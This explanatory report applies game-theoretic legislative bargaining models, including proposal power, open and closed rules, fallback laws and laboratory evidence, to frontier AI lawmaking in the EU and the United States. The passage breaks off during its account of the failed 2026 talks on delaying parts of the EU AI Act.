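# Legislative Bargaining and Coalition Models Applied to AI Lawmaking

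## Bargaining models and how the EU and Congress make law

Legislative bargaining models are mathematical models of how lawmakers who disagree settle on a text. They belong to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and are used to explain what determines a law's text and timing when many actors can block it. Lawmaking on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has been uneven so far. The EU has binding rules backed by fines. California has a transparency law in force, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

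Legislative bargaining theory grew out of a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a cake and neither eats until they agree. David Baron and John Ferejohn adapted the model to legislatures in 1989. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) surveys later work, including models with unequal voting weights, public goods, or competition among legislators for the right to propose.

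### The parts of a model

Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, built a six-part bargaining model that includes several of the best-known models as special cases.

- A set of actors. They may be individual legislators or, in applications to the EU, governments and institutions.
- An ideal point for each actor, the policy that actor likes best. Satisfaction, written *u*, falls as the law moves away from it.
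- An order of proposals. In each round chance picks a Proposer (the literature also uses "agenda setter"), the actor who decides which text goes to a vote. The odds can be equal, or one actor can hold the role every time.
- A voting rule, which is simply a list of the coalitions large enough to pass a text. Majority rule, unanimity, vetoes and a requirement for majorities in two chambers all fit this description.
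- A fallback law, written *q*: the rules that apply if no new text passes. Other names for it are the status quo and the reversion point.
- A cost of delay. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives what an agreement one round later is worth compared with one now.

The Proposer proposes a text and everyone votes. If a winning coalition accepts, the text becomes law permanently and the game ends. If not, the fallback law applies for that round and a Proposer is again chosen at random.

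A legislator deciding how to vote on a text *x* therefore compares it with waiting. Waiting brings one more round of the fallback law and then the continuation value, *v*, which is what the legislator expects to get if the current proposal fails and bargaining goes on. She votes yes when

u(x) ≥ (1 − δ) · u(q) + δ · v.

This invented example applies the formula to a scale from 0 (no duties for AI developers) to 10 (a licence before every release), with the fallback law at 1. A legislator with an ideal point of 6 loses one unit of satisfaction for every step away from it, and she expects the next round to produce a law at 5. With δ = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8, so she accepts any text between 4.2 and 7.8. With δ = 0.5 she is less patient, so waiting is worth −3 and she accepts anything between 3 and 9. A Proposer who prefers weak rules can therefore get an impatient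 supporter of strict rules to accept a weaker law than a patient one would.

The example took the continuation value as given. In a full model, it depends on what everybody will propose and accept later, and those plans depend in turn on everybody's continuation values. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which each is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Most of this literature uses a narrower concept, the stationary subgame perfect equilibrium. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) gives the usual definition. No player can profit from deviating after any history, whoever is proposing and whatever the proposal. The plans also ignore history, so a player makes the same offers every time and votes based only on what the current proposal brings. A further condition on voting removes odd equilibria in which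 everyone accepts a bad text because no single vote would change the result. Stationarity makes the models solvable, but it leaves out how real negotiators remember broken promises and repay favours.

Banks and Duggan prove that the basic bargaining model always has an equilibrium in which the first proposal passes. When policy options lie on a single line, delay is possible only if the fallback law is already in the "core", the set of policies that no winning coalition wants to overturn, and in that case the fallback law stays forever. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023. The single-line model cannot explain that delay without an added assumption, such as uncertainty about what the other side would accept.

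### Dividing a benefit or choosing a point on a line

Models also differ in what the legislators bargain over. In "divide the dollar" models, they split a fixed sum. Each cares only about their own share, and everyone gets nothing until a split passes. In spatial models, they choose one policy that applies to all of them, often a point on a line, and each wants it near their own ideal point.

Banks and Duggan object to applying the assumptions of cake-division models to general policy, because in most policy fields at least some legislators are content with the fallback law. The objection fits AI regulation well, since a lawmaker who wants no new duties on developers loses nothing when a bill fails, and the threat of deadlock puts no pressure on her. When legislators bargain over a single issue, majority rule has a stable outcome at the median ideal point, which has half the legislators on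 either side, but such a point almost never exists when they bargain over two or more issues. For nearly any text, some majority would then prefer a different one, so the outcome depends more on who proposes.

AI laws contain both kinds of bargaining. How strict a law should be overall is a spatial question. GZERO Media reported in *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* that during the 2023 talks on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for developers of foundation models, a position well towards the lenient end. Some of the choices are numbers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. New York's law starts at 10²⁶, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI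 Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so its threshold covers fewer models.

Exemptions for particular sectors or firms look more like shares of a dollar. In spring 2026, EU talks on delaying parts of the AI Act broke off without a deal. The main sticking point was how the rules should treat machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Relief for machinery mainly benefits countries that build machines. New York's law includes a similar concession, requiring only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register and publish a safety framework.

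Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, model a legislature that divides a budget between collective goods and benefits for particular districts. They find that the legislature may provide less of the collective good when the Proposer's partners care strongly about it. Those partners will accept a package containing only a modest amount, so more of the rest goes to the Proposer's own district. Nobody has tested this on AI law. If it carries over, the lawmakers keenest on safety rules could vote for a weaker text that exempts the Proposer's favoured industries. The analogy is loose, however, because the model's budget is fixed, whereas exempting one sector does not use up the exemptions available to another.

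### The EU's ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the same text in up to three readings. *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte's briefing for members of the Parliament, describes how this works in practice.

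One parliamentary committee normally takes the lead, and one of its members, the rapporteur, leads work on the proposal. The committee adopts a report and decides whether to open negotiations based on it. A tenth of the Parliament's members can force the full Parliament to vote on that negotiating mandate. Members forced such votes on 20 of the 187 first-reading committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term, and the Parliament overturned none. The Council meanwhile settles its own position, which usually requires a qualified majority of 55% of member states holding 65% of the EU's population.

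Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue, an informal negotiation on one text. The treaties do not mention trilogues, which began in the 1990s and became routine. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team, which should also include a "shadow" rapporteur from each political group that wants to take part. Everyone works from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Staff handle many of the technical points between the political meetings. In the 2019–2024 term, the institutions handled 415 legislative files and concluded 118 of them without a trilogue. They held 973 trilogues on the rest, an average of a little over three per file.

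A provisional agreement goes back to the committee for a single vote, then to the full Parliament and the Council. Members of the Parliament may still propose amendments, but passing one would reopen the negotiation with the Council, and most agreements go through without substantial change. This last stage is close to a closed rule in the bargaining models, where legislators vote on a proposal as it stands, whereas an open rule lets them amend it first. The Parliament and Council settled 86% of files at first reading in that term and the remaining 14% early in the second.

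The Proposer in this procedure is formally the Commission, since the other two bodies cannot start a law themselves, but by the final vote it is whoever wrote the fourth column. The Commission's role in the trilogue is disputed. Its official task is to help the two sides reconcile their positions, but Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it often acts as a committed negotiator for its own draft, and in exceptional cases this can end with the Commission withdrawing the proposal.

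### The path of a US bill

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, so the United States has no counterpart to the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws. But time on the agenda is scarce. Each bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills die there. The leaders of the majority party then control whether a surviving bill reaches the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee usually sets the terms of debate and can choose a closed rule, an open rule or something in between. A simple majority can then pass the bill. Senators have more freedom to offer amendments and extend debate. Ending debate requires a cloture vote, which normally needs 60 of the 100 senators.

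Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can then sign it or veto it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its supporters must start again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

Banks and Duggan show how to write such a procedure into a model as a voting rule. Following the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, they simplify Congress to one chamber. A coalition wins if it contains two thirds of the legislators, or three fifths of them plus the president. With 100 legislators, a bill needs 60 votes if the president supports it and 67 if not. The pivot is the legislator whose vote decides whether a threshold is met, and a Proposer has to satisfy the relevant pivot as well as the median member. Outcomes may also depend on more than positions on the line. In *Spatial Models of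 Legislative Effectiveness* (2019), lawmakers also differ in how good a proposal they can craft. An effective lawmaker can pass a text some way from the median's ideal point, and gridlock depends partly on how popular the fallback law is.

### Frontier AI rules in force in December 2026

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data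 Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement begins in August 2027 (Cleary Gottlieb, *EU AI Act*, 2025). California is the only US state with a frontier AI law in effect, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). No general federal statute binds frontier developers. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework by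 September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), and it has not enacted one since.

### Published models of AI legislation

No published work appears to apply a formal bargaining model to AI legislation in the EU or Congress. Any bargaining account of the AI Act or a congressional AI bill is therefore a reconstruction from general theory, and any number assigned to a lawmaker's preferences is illustrative unless someone has measured it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) formally models bargaining about AI, but between companies rather than lawmakers. One firm builds a general-purpose model, others adapt it to particular uses, and they bargain over how to share the proceeds. The paper's conclusion lists the societal interests in AI regulation as a subject for later work.

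The closest study of lawmakers, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, is a statistical analysis of state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and more than 1,700 individual votes on 32 roll calls. States were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation was rising, and more likely to do so under Democratic control. Liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, while bills to promote economic development showed no clear partisan pattern. Modelers could use these results as a first guess at legislators' ideal points, since party is some guide to their positions on consumer protection but a poor guide to their positions on promoting the industry. The votes all predate the state laws on frontier models, whose main concern, catastrophic risk,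 may divide legislators differently.

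## How much the power to propose is worth

Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, the original "divide the dollar" model of a legislature, is the usual starting point for measuring the advantage of writing the proposal. Each legislator has one vote, but the Proposer gets much more than anyone else.

### The closed rule

In each round, one of n legislators is chosen at random, with equal probability, to be the Proposer. She proposes a division of the benefit, and under a closed rule everyone votes on it without amendments. It needs q votes to pass, including her own. If it fails, the benefit shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous value and a new round begins. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Knight 2004) derives the outcome for simple majority rule, and the same steps work for any quota q.

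1. After a failed vote, all legislators have the same prospects: the same chance of proposing next and the same chance of joining the next winning coalition. Each therefore expects a share of 1/n, which is worth δ/n today.
2. A legislator votes yes if the proposal gives her at least δ/n, since rejecting it would bring her no more.
3. The Proposer needs q − 1 colleagues. She picks them at random, offers each exactly δ/n and leaves the others with nothing.
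4. She keeps the remainder, 1 − δ(q − 1)/n.

Waiting would be worth only δ/n to the Proposer too, so she makes an offer that will pass, and the first round always ends in agreement. A legislator proposes with probability 1/n and becomes a partner who receives a share with probability (q − 1)/n. Her expected share is exactly 1/n, which matches the expectation in the first step.

Suppose five lawmakers are drafting an AI law, and each represents one industry that wants relief from it. They have agreed on the total amount of relief and are now dividing it. With δ = 0.9, a proposer must offer a lawmaker's industry 0.9/5 = 0.18 of that total to win the lawmaker's vote.

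| Votes needed | Proposer's industry | Each partner's industry | Industries with no relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 |

Before the Proposer is randomly chosen, each lawmaker's expected share is 0.2 under all three rules. A higher quota doesn't change that average, but it makes the final division more even because the Proposer has to give shares to more partners.

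The Proposer's advantage comes from members' impatience and the threat of exclusion. If members were perfectly patient (δ = 1), she would keep just 0.2 under unanimity, the same as everyone else, but 0.6 under simple majority rule, because a partner who rejects 0.2 now may be left out of the next coalition. Under the formula, a Proposer who needs a simple majority in a large legislature of patient members keeps about half of the benefit.

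### Unequal chances of proposing

Real legislators rarely have equal chances of proposing. In *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, Eraslan lets the chances differ and proves that the model still gives each legislator a single expected payoff whenever a law can pass without unanimity. If all legislators are equally patient, a higher chance of proposing never lowers a legislator's payoff.

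Kalandrakis (2004) proves in *Proposal Rights and Political Power* that for any voting rule and any division of expected benefits, some assignment of proposal rights produces that division. In one of his examples, one member of a three-member committee can pass any proposal alone and is also more patient than her colleagues. If she proposes only about 3% of the time, she can expect no more than a ninth of the benefit. Her colleagues need her vote whenever they propose, but she will accept a small share because she expects little from future rounds. By contrast, in some cases no change to the voting rule would produce a given division.

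Kalandrakis concludes that people who design constitutions pay too much attention to votes and too little to who drafts proposals. He points to the Council of the EU, where votes depend partly on population but small and large countries take equal turns in the presidency.

### Why the model leaves out promises and grudges

These results depend on stationary strategies, which ignore earlier rounds. Without that restriction, the model predicts almost nothing. Baron and Ferejohn proved that under majority rule, any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five legislators and they are patient enough.

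Threats produce this result. Suppose all five lawmakers expect an equal split. If one proposes to keep 0.64 of the total, the others vote her down because they expect the next Proposer to leave her out and reward those who rejected her plan. When lawmakers lose little by waiting, they gain by carrying out the threat, so nobody tries to take more than an equal share. Different threats could just as well support giving everything to one member.

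Baron and Ferejohn defend stationarity by arguing that plans of this kind are too complicated. Baron and Ehud Kalai later made the argument precise by measuring the complexity of strategies, and found that the 1989 equilibrium is the simplest one for majority rule. That is a good reason to study the stationary equilibrium first, but it is weak evidence about how real legislators behave. We need experiments to find out whether people ignore the past when they bargain.

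### The open rule and a correction to it

Under an open rule, a second legislator is chosen at random after the Proposer makes a proposal. The second legislator can endorse the proposal, which brings it to a final vote, or offer an amendment. In the original model, members then choose between the two, and the winner goes into the next round, where another legislator may endorse or amend it. Each extra round discounts everyone's payoff by a factor of δ.

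The Proposer must offer a colleague more for an endorsement under the open rule than for a vote under the closed rule. A colleague who amends takes over the Proposer's role, so she will endorse only if her share matches the discounted value of that role. The Proposer usually does better to offer that much to only some colleagues and risk that chance will pick someone else. With five members and δ = 0.8, the Proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's model keeps 0.68 under the closed rule and gives two partners 0.16 each. Under the open rule, she keeps 0.52 and gives the partners 0.24 each, and the first proposal has only an even chance of passing in the first round.

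Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found that Baron and Ferejohn had tacitly and mistakenly assumed that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also be willing to endorse it. Once someone has endorsed a proposal, the only alternative to passing it is to start again from nothing, so a legislator who would have amended it, given the chance, may still vote for it. The Proposer can pay the high price to a few endorsers and a much lower one to just enough other members to complete a majority.

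Britz and Gersbach calculate that in a legislature of 51 very patient members (δ close to 1), the Proposer gives only seven colleagues enough to endorse her proposal. Those seven get a share of 0.054 each, another 18 members get about 0.02 each for their votes, 25 get nothing, and she keeps 0.27. Any given proposal has a 14% chance of endorsement, so agreement comes after an average delay of 6.14 rounds. Baron and Ferejohn's reasoning implies 25 endorsers and an average delay of one round, but under Britz and Gersbach's equations, winning that many endorsers would leave the Proposer only about 0.06. Britz and Gersbach's open rule is therefore slower and less equal than Baron and Ferejohn's analysis suggested, though still much more equal than the closed rule, under which the Proposer would keep 0.51.

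For patient members, the number of endorsers is roughly the square root of the size of the legislature, so delay grows with size. In a chamber of 435, the size of the US House, the formula gives 21 endorsers and a delay of about 20 rounds. Delay barely reduces the expected benefit when δ is close to 1, but at δ = 0.5 it reduces it by two thirds in the 51-member legislature. Every member, even those who do not propose first, would then expect more under a closed rule. Britz and Gersbach study one class of simple strategies and do not rule out other equilibria with different properties.

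They suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule and then putting its text to the full legislature under a closed rule. The European Parliament's procedure is similar, except that a trilogue with the Council comes between the two stages.

### Tests in the laboratory

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) reports the first experiment to compare the two rules. Groups of five students divided $25, with δ = 0.8, in four sessions under each rule. Most sessions had 15 elections, each of which continued until a division passed. All five students wrote down a proposal, and a die roll decided whose would count. Participants received new identification numbers for every election, so nobody could build a reputation. The observed dollar amounts below are averages for the proposals that passed.

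| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-largest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Passed in first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

As predicted, Proposers took more than their partners under both rules, took more under the closed rule than under the open one, and faced delay mainly under the open rule. But the amounts were far from the predicted ones. Coalitions were also larger under the open rule. In the last five elections, most Proposers under that rule paid more colleagues than they needed, and 4% of proposals left two members with a combined $2 or less, compared with 65% under the closed rule. The experiment cannot test Britz and Gersbach's correction because, with five members, their analysis and the original one both predict two endorsers.

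*Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) tests whether votes or the power to propose matters more. Three participants divided $30 under a closed rule, each casting a block of votes. In some sessions the blocks were equal, and in others two people had 45 votes each and the third had nine. Any two blocks made a majority in both cases, so the model predicts that the extra votes are worthless and that the Proposer always keeps two thirds when δ = 1. A rival theory, Gamson's law, predicts that coalition partners share the benefit in proportion to their votes.

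The results favoured the model on votes. Experienced participants with nine votes asked for about as much as those with 45. But Proposers took only about half the money. When the experimenters lowered δ to 0.5, the Proposer's predicted share rose to 0.83, but experienced Proposers took 0.59 on average.

*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018 and found the same general pattern. The most common coalition was a minimal winning one, which would lose its majority if any member left. Proposers demanded more than others, and most groups agreed without delay. Results were closer to the equilibrium when participants had more experience or could talk to each other.

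### Why Proposers take less than the model predicts

One reason is that voters refuse small shares. In the five-person experiment, participants rejected every first-round share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more. Five dollars is an equal fifth of the money, an obvious standard of fairness for someone who has not worked out a continuation value. Participants seemed to care only about their own fair share, since they readily voted for proposals that gave other members nothing.

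Even so, Proposers could have taken more. From the voting records, Frechette and colleagues calculated that a $15–$5–$5 split would have earned a closed-rule Proposer $13.38 on average, allowing for rejections, but almost no one proposed it. The equilibrium split of $17–$4–$4 would have earned only $7.76, because it would often have been rejected. In a second experiment, the researchers ran 25 elections and added a graduate student who was instructed to make increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, Proposers were asking for $12.05 on average, so inexperience explains some of the shortfall. But when the student proposed the equilibrium split or something close to it, none of the intended partners voted yes.

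In the three-block experiment, by contrast, Proposers were already doing about as well as they could. Voters often rejected offers between a third and a half. Given those rejections, Frechette and colleagues found that the most profitable offer to a partner was 45% to 50% of the money when δ was 1, so keeping half was a sensible choice.

Fairness may not be a fixed preference, though. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three bargain for one, two or three rounds. A proposal needed two votes to pass. If the proposal failed in the one-round game, one of the two voters would get 90% of the prize and the other 5%, so it was easy to see which voter would accept a smaller share. In the main three-round game, everyone would get nothing if every proposal failed, and participants always knew who would propose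 next.

In theory, the first Proposer can take almost everything in all of these games. In the three-round game, whoever proposes last can take the whole prize. A player who will not propose last therefore expects nothing from the final round and should accept an offer of nothing in the second, so the second Proposer can also take it all. The same reasoning applies in the first round. Each step is simple, but players have to combine them and trust others to do the same.

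At the University of California, Irvine, the proportion of accepted first-round proposals that split the prize equally within a coalition rose from 13% in the one-round game to 81% in the three-round game. At Caltech, whose students have higher average maths scores, it rose from 22% to 52%. Voters at both universities took inequality into account only in the three-round game. If a general dislike of inequality explained proposers' low shares, it should have affected votes in the one-round game too.

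Agranov and colleagues also show why confusion favours equal splits. Suppose a Proposer doesn't know what a partner will accept and treats every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An offer of x then passes with probability x and leaves her 1 − x. If it fails, her expected payoff is d. Her best offer is therefore (1 − d)/2. If she expects nothing after a failure, she offers half, and if she expects 0.2, she offers 0.4 and keeps 0.6.

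A Proposer who expects retaliation after a failed vote also has reason to ask for less. Baranski and Morton found that participants punished the unsuccessful Proposer and her supporters after such votes, which stationary strategies rule out. The three-block experiment showed no sign of this, but the pooled data are better evidence because they cover many more failed votes.

All these experiments used students and small sums. Legislators know their procedures well and have staff to count votes, which might bring them closer to the equilibrium. But bargaining over a real law is much more complicated than a three-round game, and if Agranov and colleagues are right about complexity, this should move legislators further from the equilibrium.

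### Evidence from highways and earmarks

Knight (2005), in *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, tested the model on road projects that Congress assigned to individual districts in 1991 ($5 billion) and 1998 ($8 billion). The procedure was close to a closed rule. The House transportation committee drew up the list of projects, and no member could offer a competing list. The Rules Committee allowed votes on only 12 of more than 50 proposed amendments in 1991 and on six of more than 30 in 1998. In 1998 the House voted 337 to 79 against an amendment to strip out all the projects. The 2004 version of the study opens with the Oklahoma congressman Steve Largent, who said "my vote was not for sale", so he had turned down $15 million in projects for Tulsa.

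Members of the committee secured more project money for their districts than other representatives did. The evidence for the exact amounts the model implies was mixed. But representatives may join a transportation committee because their districts already need roads, in which case the extra money would reflect need rather than the power to propose. Knight used statistical methods designed to separate the two.

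In a separate study, Knight compared House and Senate earmarks (money set aside for particular projects) from 1995 to 2003. Small states did better in the Senate. More than 80% of their advantage came from two sources consistent with the model. They had seats on the appropriations committee, which drafts the spending bills, and their senators asked for less in return for their votes because small states pay less of the federal tax that funds the projects.

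Parties in European cabinets receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, with no large bonus for the prime minister's party. This seems to contradict the Baron–Ferejohn model, but Frechette and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. They simulated 198 elections in which all players followed the model's equilibrium exactly, then ran the kind of regression that researchers use on cabinets. Shares still appeared to rise with votes, because larger blocks got to propose more often.

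### Who gains exemptions in an AI law

Applying the model to exemptions from AI laws is again a reconstruction. The model fits best when the exemption goes to an industry concentrated in certain places, such as machinery. It fits New York's revenue threshold less well, because the threshold spares smaller developers wherever they are based.

For relief of this kind, the model implies that the industries closest to the bill's drafters gain the most. The drafters are the trilogue negotiators in the EU, and the committee chairs and party leaders in Congress. Industries whose representatives complete the majority would get something, but even a large, well-organised industry could get nothing if the bill can pass without its representatives' votes. The experiments suggest a smaller bonus for drafters than the formula does. In the five-person experiment, proposers under the closed rule got a third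 of the money, compared with an equal share of a fifth and a predicted share of about two thirds.

Procedure should affect how many industries get relief. A law that needs a large majority, as in the Council, should contain exemptions for more industries than one that needs a bare majority, and so should a law that members can freely amend. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, relief should be more concentrated. The US House has moved in that direction, with the share of bills under restrictive amendment rules rising from 15% in 1977–78 to 66% in 1991–92, according to figures that Frechette and colleagues cite.

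Researchers could test these predictions much as Knight did for roads, by comparing successive drafts of an AI law with the industries in the drafters' constituencies. They would need to estimate how much each exemption is worth to each constituency, and those figures are harder to get than highway budgets. They would also have to account for lawmakers who seek a role in AI policy because their region already has a large technology or manufacturing sector.

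The concessions needed to win a vote for an AI law probably also vary more than the formula allows. A lawmaker who is content with no AI law can hold out for generous exemptions, so a proposer can concede the least to those who most want the law to pass. Participants found such partners easily in the simple, one-round games that Agranov and colleagues ran, where practically every Proposer who sought a single partner chose the one with the most to lose from failure. In a negotiation over frontier AI, the home industries of the law's strongest supporters would therefore get less relief than those of its reluctant supporters.

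## The fallback law and the 2026 delay of the EU AI Act

Failure is equally bad for everyone in the Baron–Ferejohn model, but legislators amending an existing law often differ in how much they like that law, which is the fallback if they don't agree. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 agenda-setter model shows how a Proposer can exploit someone who dislikes the fallback law. The model suits the EU's 2026 talks on delaying parts of the AI Act because all the negotiators knew the fallback law and the day it would take effect.

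### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal modeled a public agency that needs voters to approve its budget. The agency wants to spend more than the voters do, and only it can propose a budget. If the voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a level set by an earlier rule.

The same reasoning applies to how strict an AI law should be. Let *p* be the Proposer's ideal point and *s* the fallback law. In this section *v* is the ideal point of the approver, the actor whose consent the Proposer needs. Suppose the fallback is more lenient than the approver wants, and the Proposer wants a stricter law than the approver does, so that s < v < p. The approver accepts any text that is at least as close to v as the fallback is. Those texts run from s to the point equally far away on the other side, 2v − s. The Proposer picks the one she likes best, so

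outcome = the smaller of p and 2v − s.

The table uses invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, with v = 40 and p = 90.

| Fallback law | Texts the approver accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 only | 40 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 (no change) |

With a fallback of 10, the approver accepts a law at 70, because the law is 30 points stricter than she wants and the fallback is 30 points more lenient. With a fallback of 30, she rejects anything stricter than 50. Each point the fallback moves away from the approver's ideal therefore lets the Proposer move the law one point closer to the Proposer's own ideal, until the law reaches it. If the fallback lies between the two ideal points, as at 60, any change that helps one of them hurts the other, so the old law stays in force.

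These results hold only if the Proposer knows what the approver will accept and can make one final offer. An approver who could amend the text would move it to 40, whatever the fallback was.

### When the Proposer can try again

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a Proposer who can make a new proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. In each round, voters choose between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The winner of the last vote becomes law. Voters look ahead to later rounds, and the Proposer cannot commit to later proposals.

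Given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy from any fallback if and only if the choice is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. When the options are finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the number of rounds she needs is at most the number of options minus one.

In their example, the Proposer ranks four policies in the order w, x, y, z. The fallback is z, her least favourite, and there are three rounds. Three voters with these rankings produce the result:

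| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The Proposer offers y, then x, then w, and all three pass. The voters foresee that if they accept y in the first round, they will end up with w, and if they reject it, the two remaining rounds will take them from z to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y. All three voters prefer z to w, but they cannot keep z because voters 2 and 3 would vote to replace it with y in the last round.

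When all possible texts lie on a single line, extra rounds usually add nothing. Once the law in the earlier example has moved from 10 to 70, the Proposer dislikes every text that the approver would prefer. Ali and colleagues show that the condition typically fails when legislators bargain over one or two issues and almost always holds with three or more. It also holds whenever the Proposer can add transfers or local spending to the bill, provided that no single voter has a veto. With transfers and simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. A Proposer therefore gains by bundling separate issues, even ones on which the existing law suits her. She also needs a deadline, since she has much less power in earlier models that let legislators reopen a decision forever.

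The original fallback matters again when someone has a veto, because she can refuse any path that ends in a law she likes less than the fallback. The Parliament and the Council each have a veto in the ordinary legislative procedure.

### Why the August 2026 deadline became a problem

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models, apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some, which lawyers call stand-alone systems, are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or policing. Others are safety components of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, medical devices and toys. Under the original Act, the duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Omnibus Agreement*.

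Companies were meant to show compliance by following technical standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Both bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. Many national authorities were not ready either. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators cited both delays as reasons compliance would cost more than they had expected.

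The fallback law therefore became harsher in practice, although its text had not changed. Companies would have had to meet the same requirements by the same date, but with little guidance.

### The proposal and the failed talks

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The high-risk duties would start once the Commission had decided that standards and other support were available, as the legal publisher Mondaq describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The latest start dates would be December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products.

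The Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, longform.social reports. The Parliament and the Council already agreed on much, according to a comparison by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Both turned the Commission's latest dates into fixed ones. Both insisted that companies register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, a duty the Commission wanted to drop. Both also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Public anger over such images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had prompted the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

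The main dispute was over AI in products. The Act lists product safety laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A laws must follow both the relevant safety law and the Act's high-risk rules. For products covered by Section B, only the sector's law applies directly, and the EU later adds matching AI requirements to it. The Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B.

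The European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's centre-right group, led the push for this exemption. Industry groups and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported it, and Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Several member states and the centre-left opposed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the day before the talks, Merz's coalition partners in the German parliament, the Social Democrats, sent their European colleagues a letter marked "VERY URGENT!" asking them to resist the exemption. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

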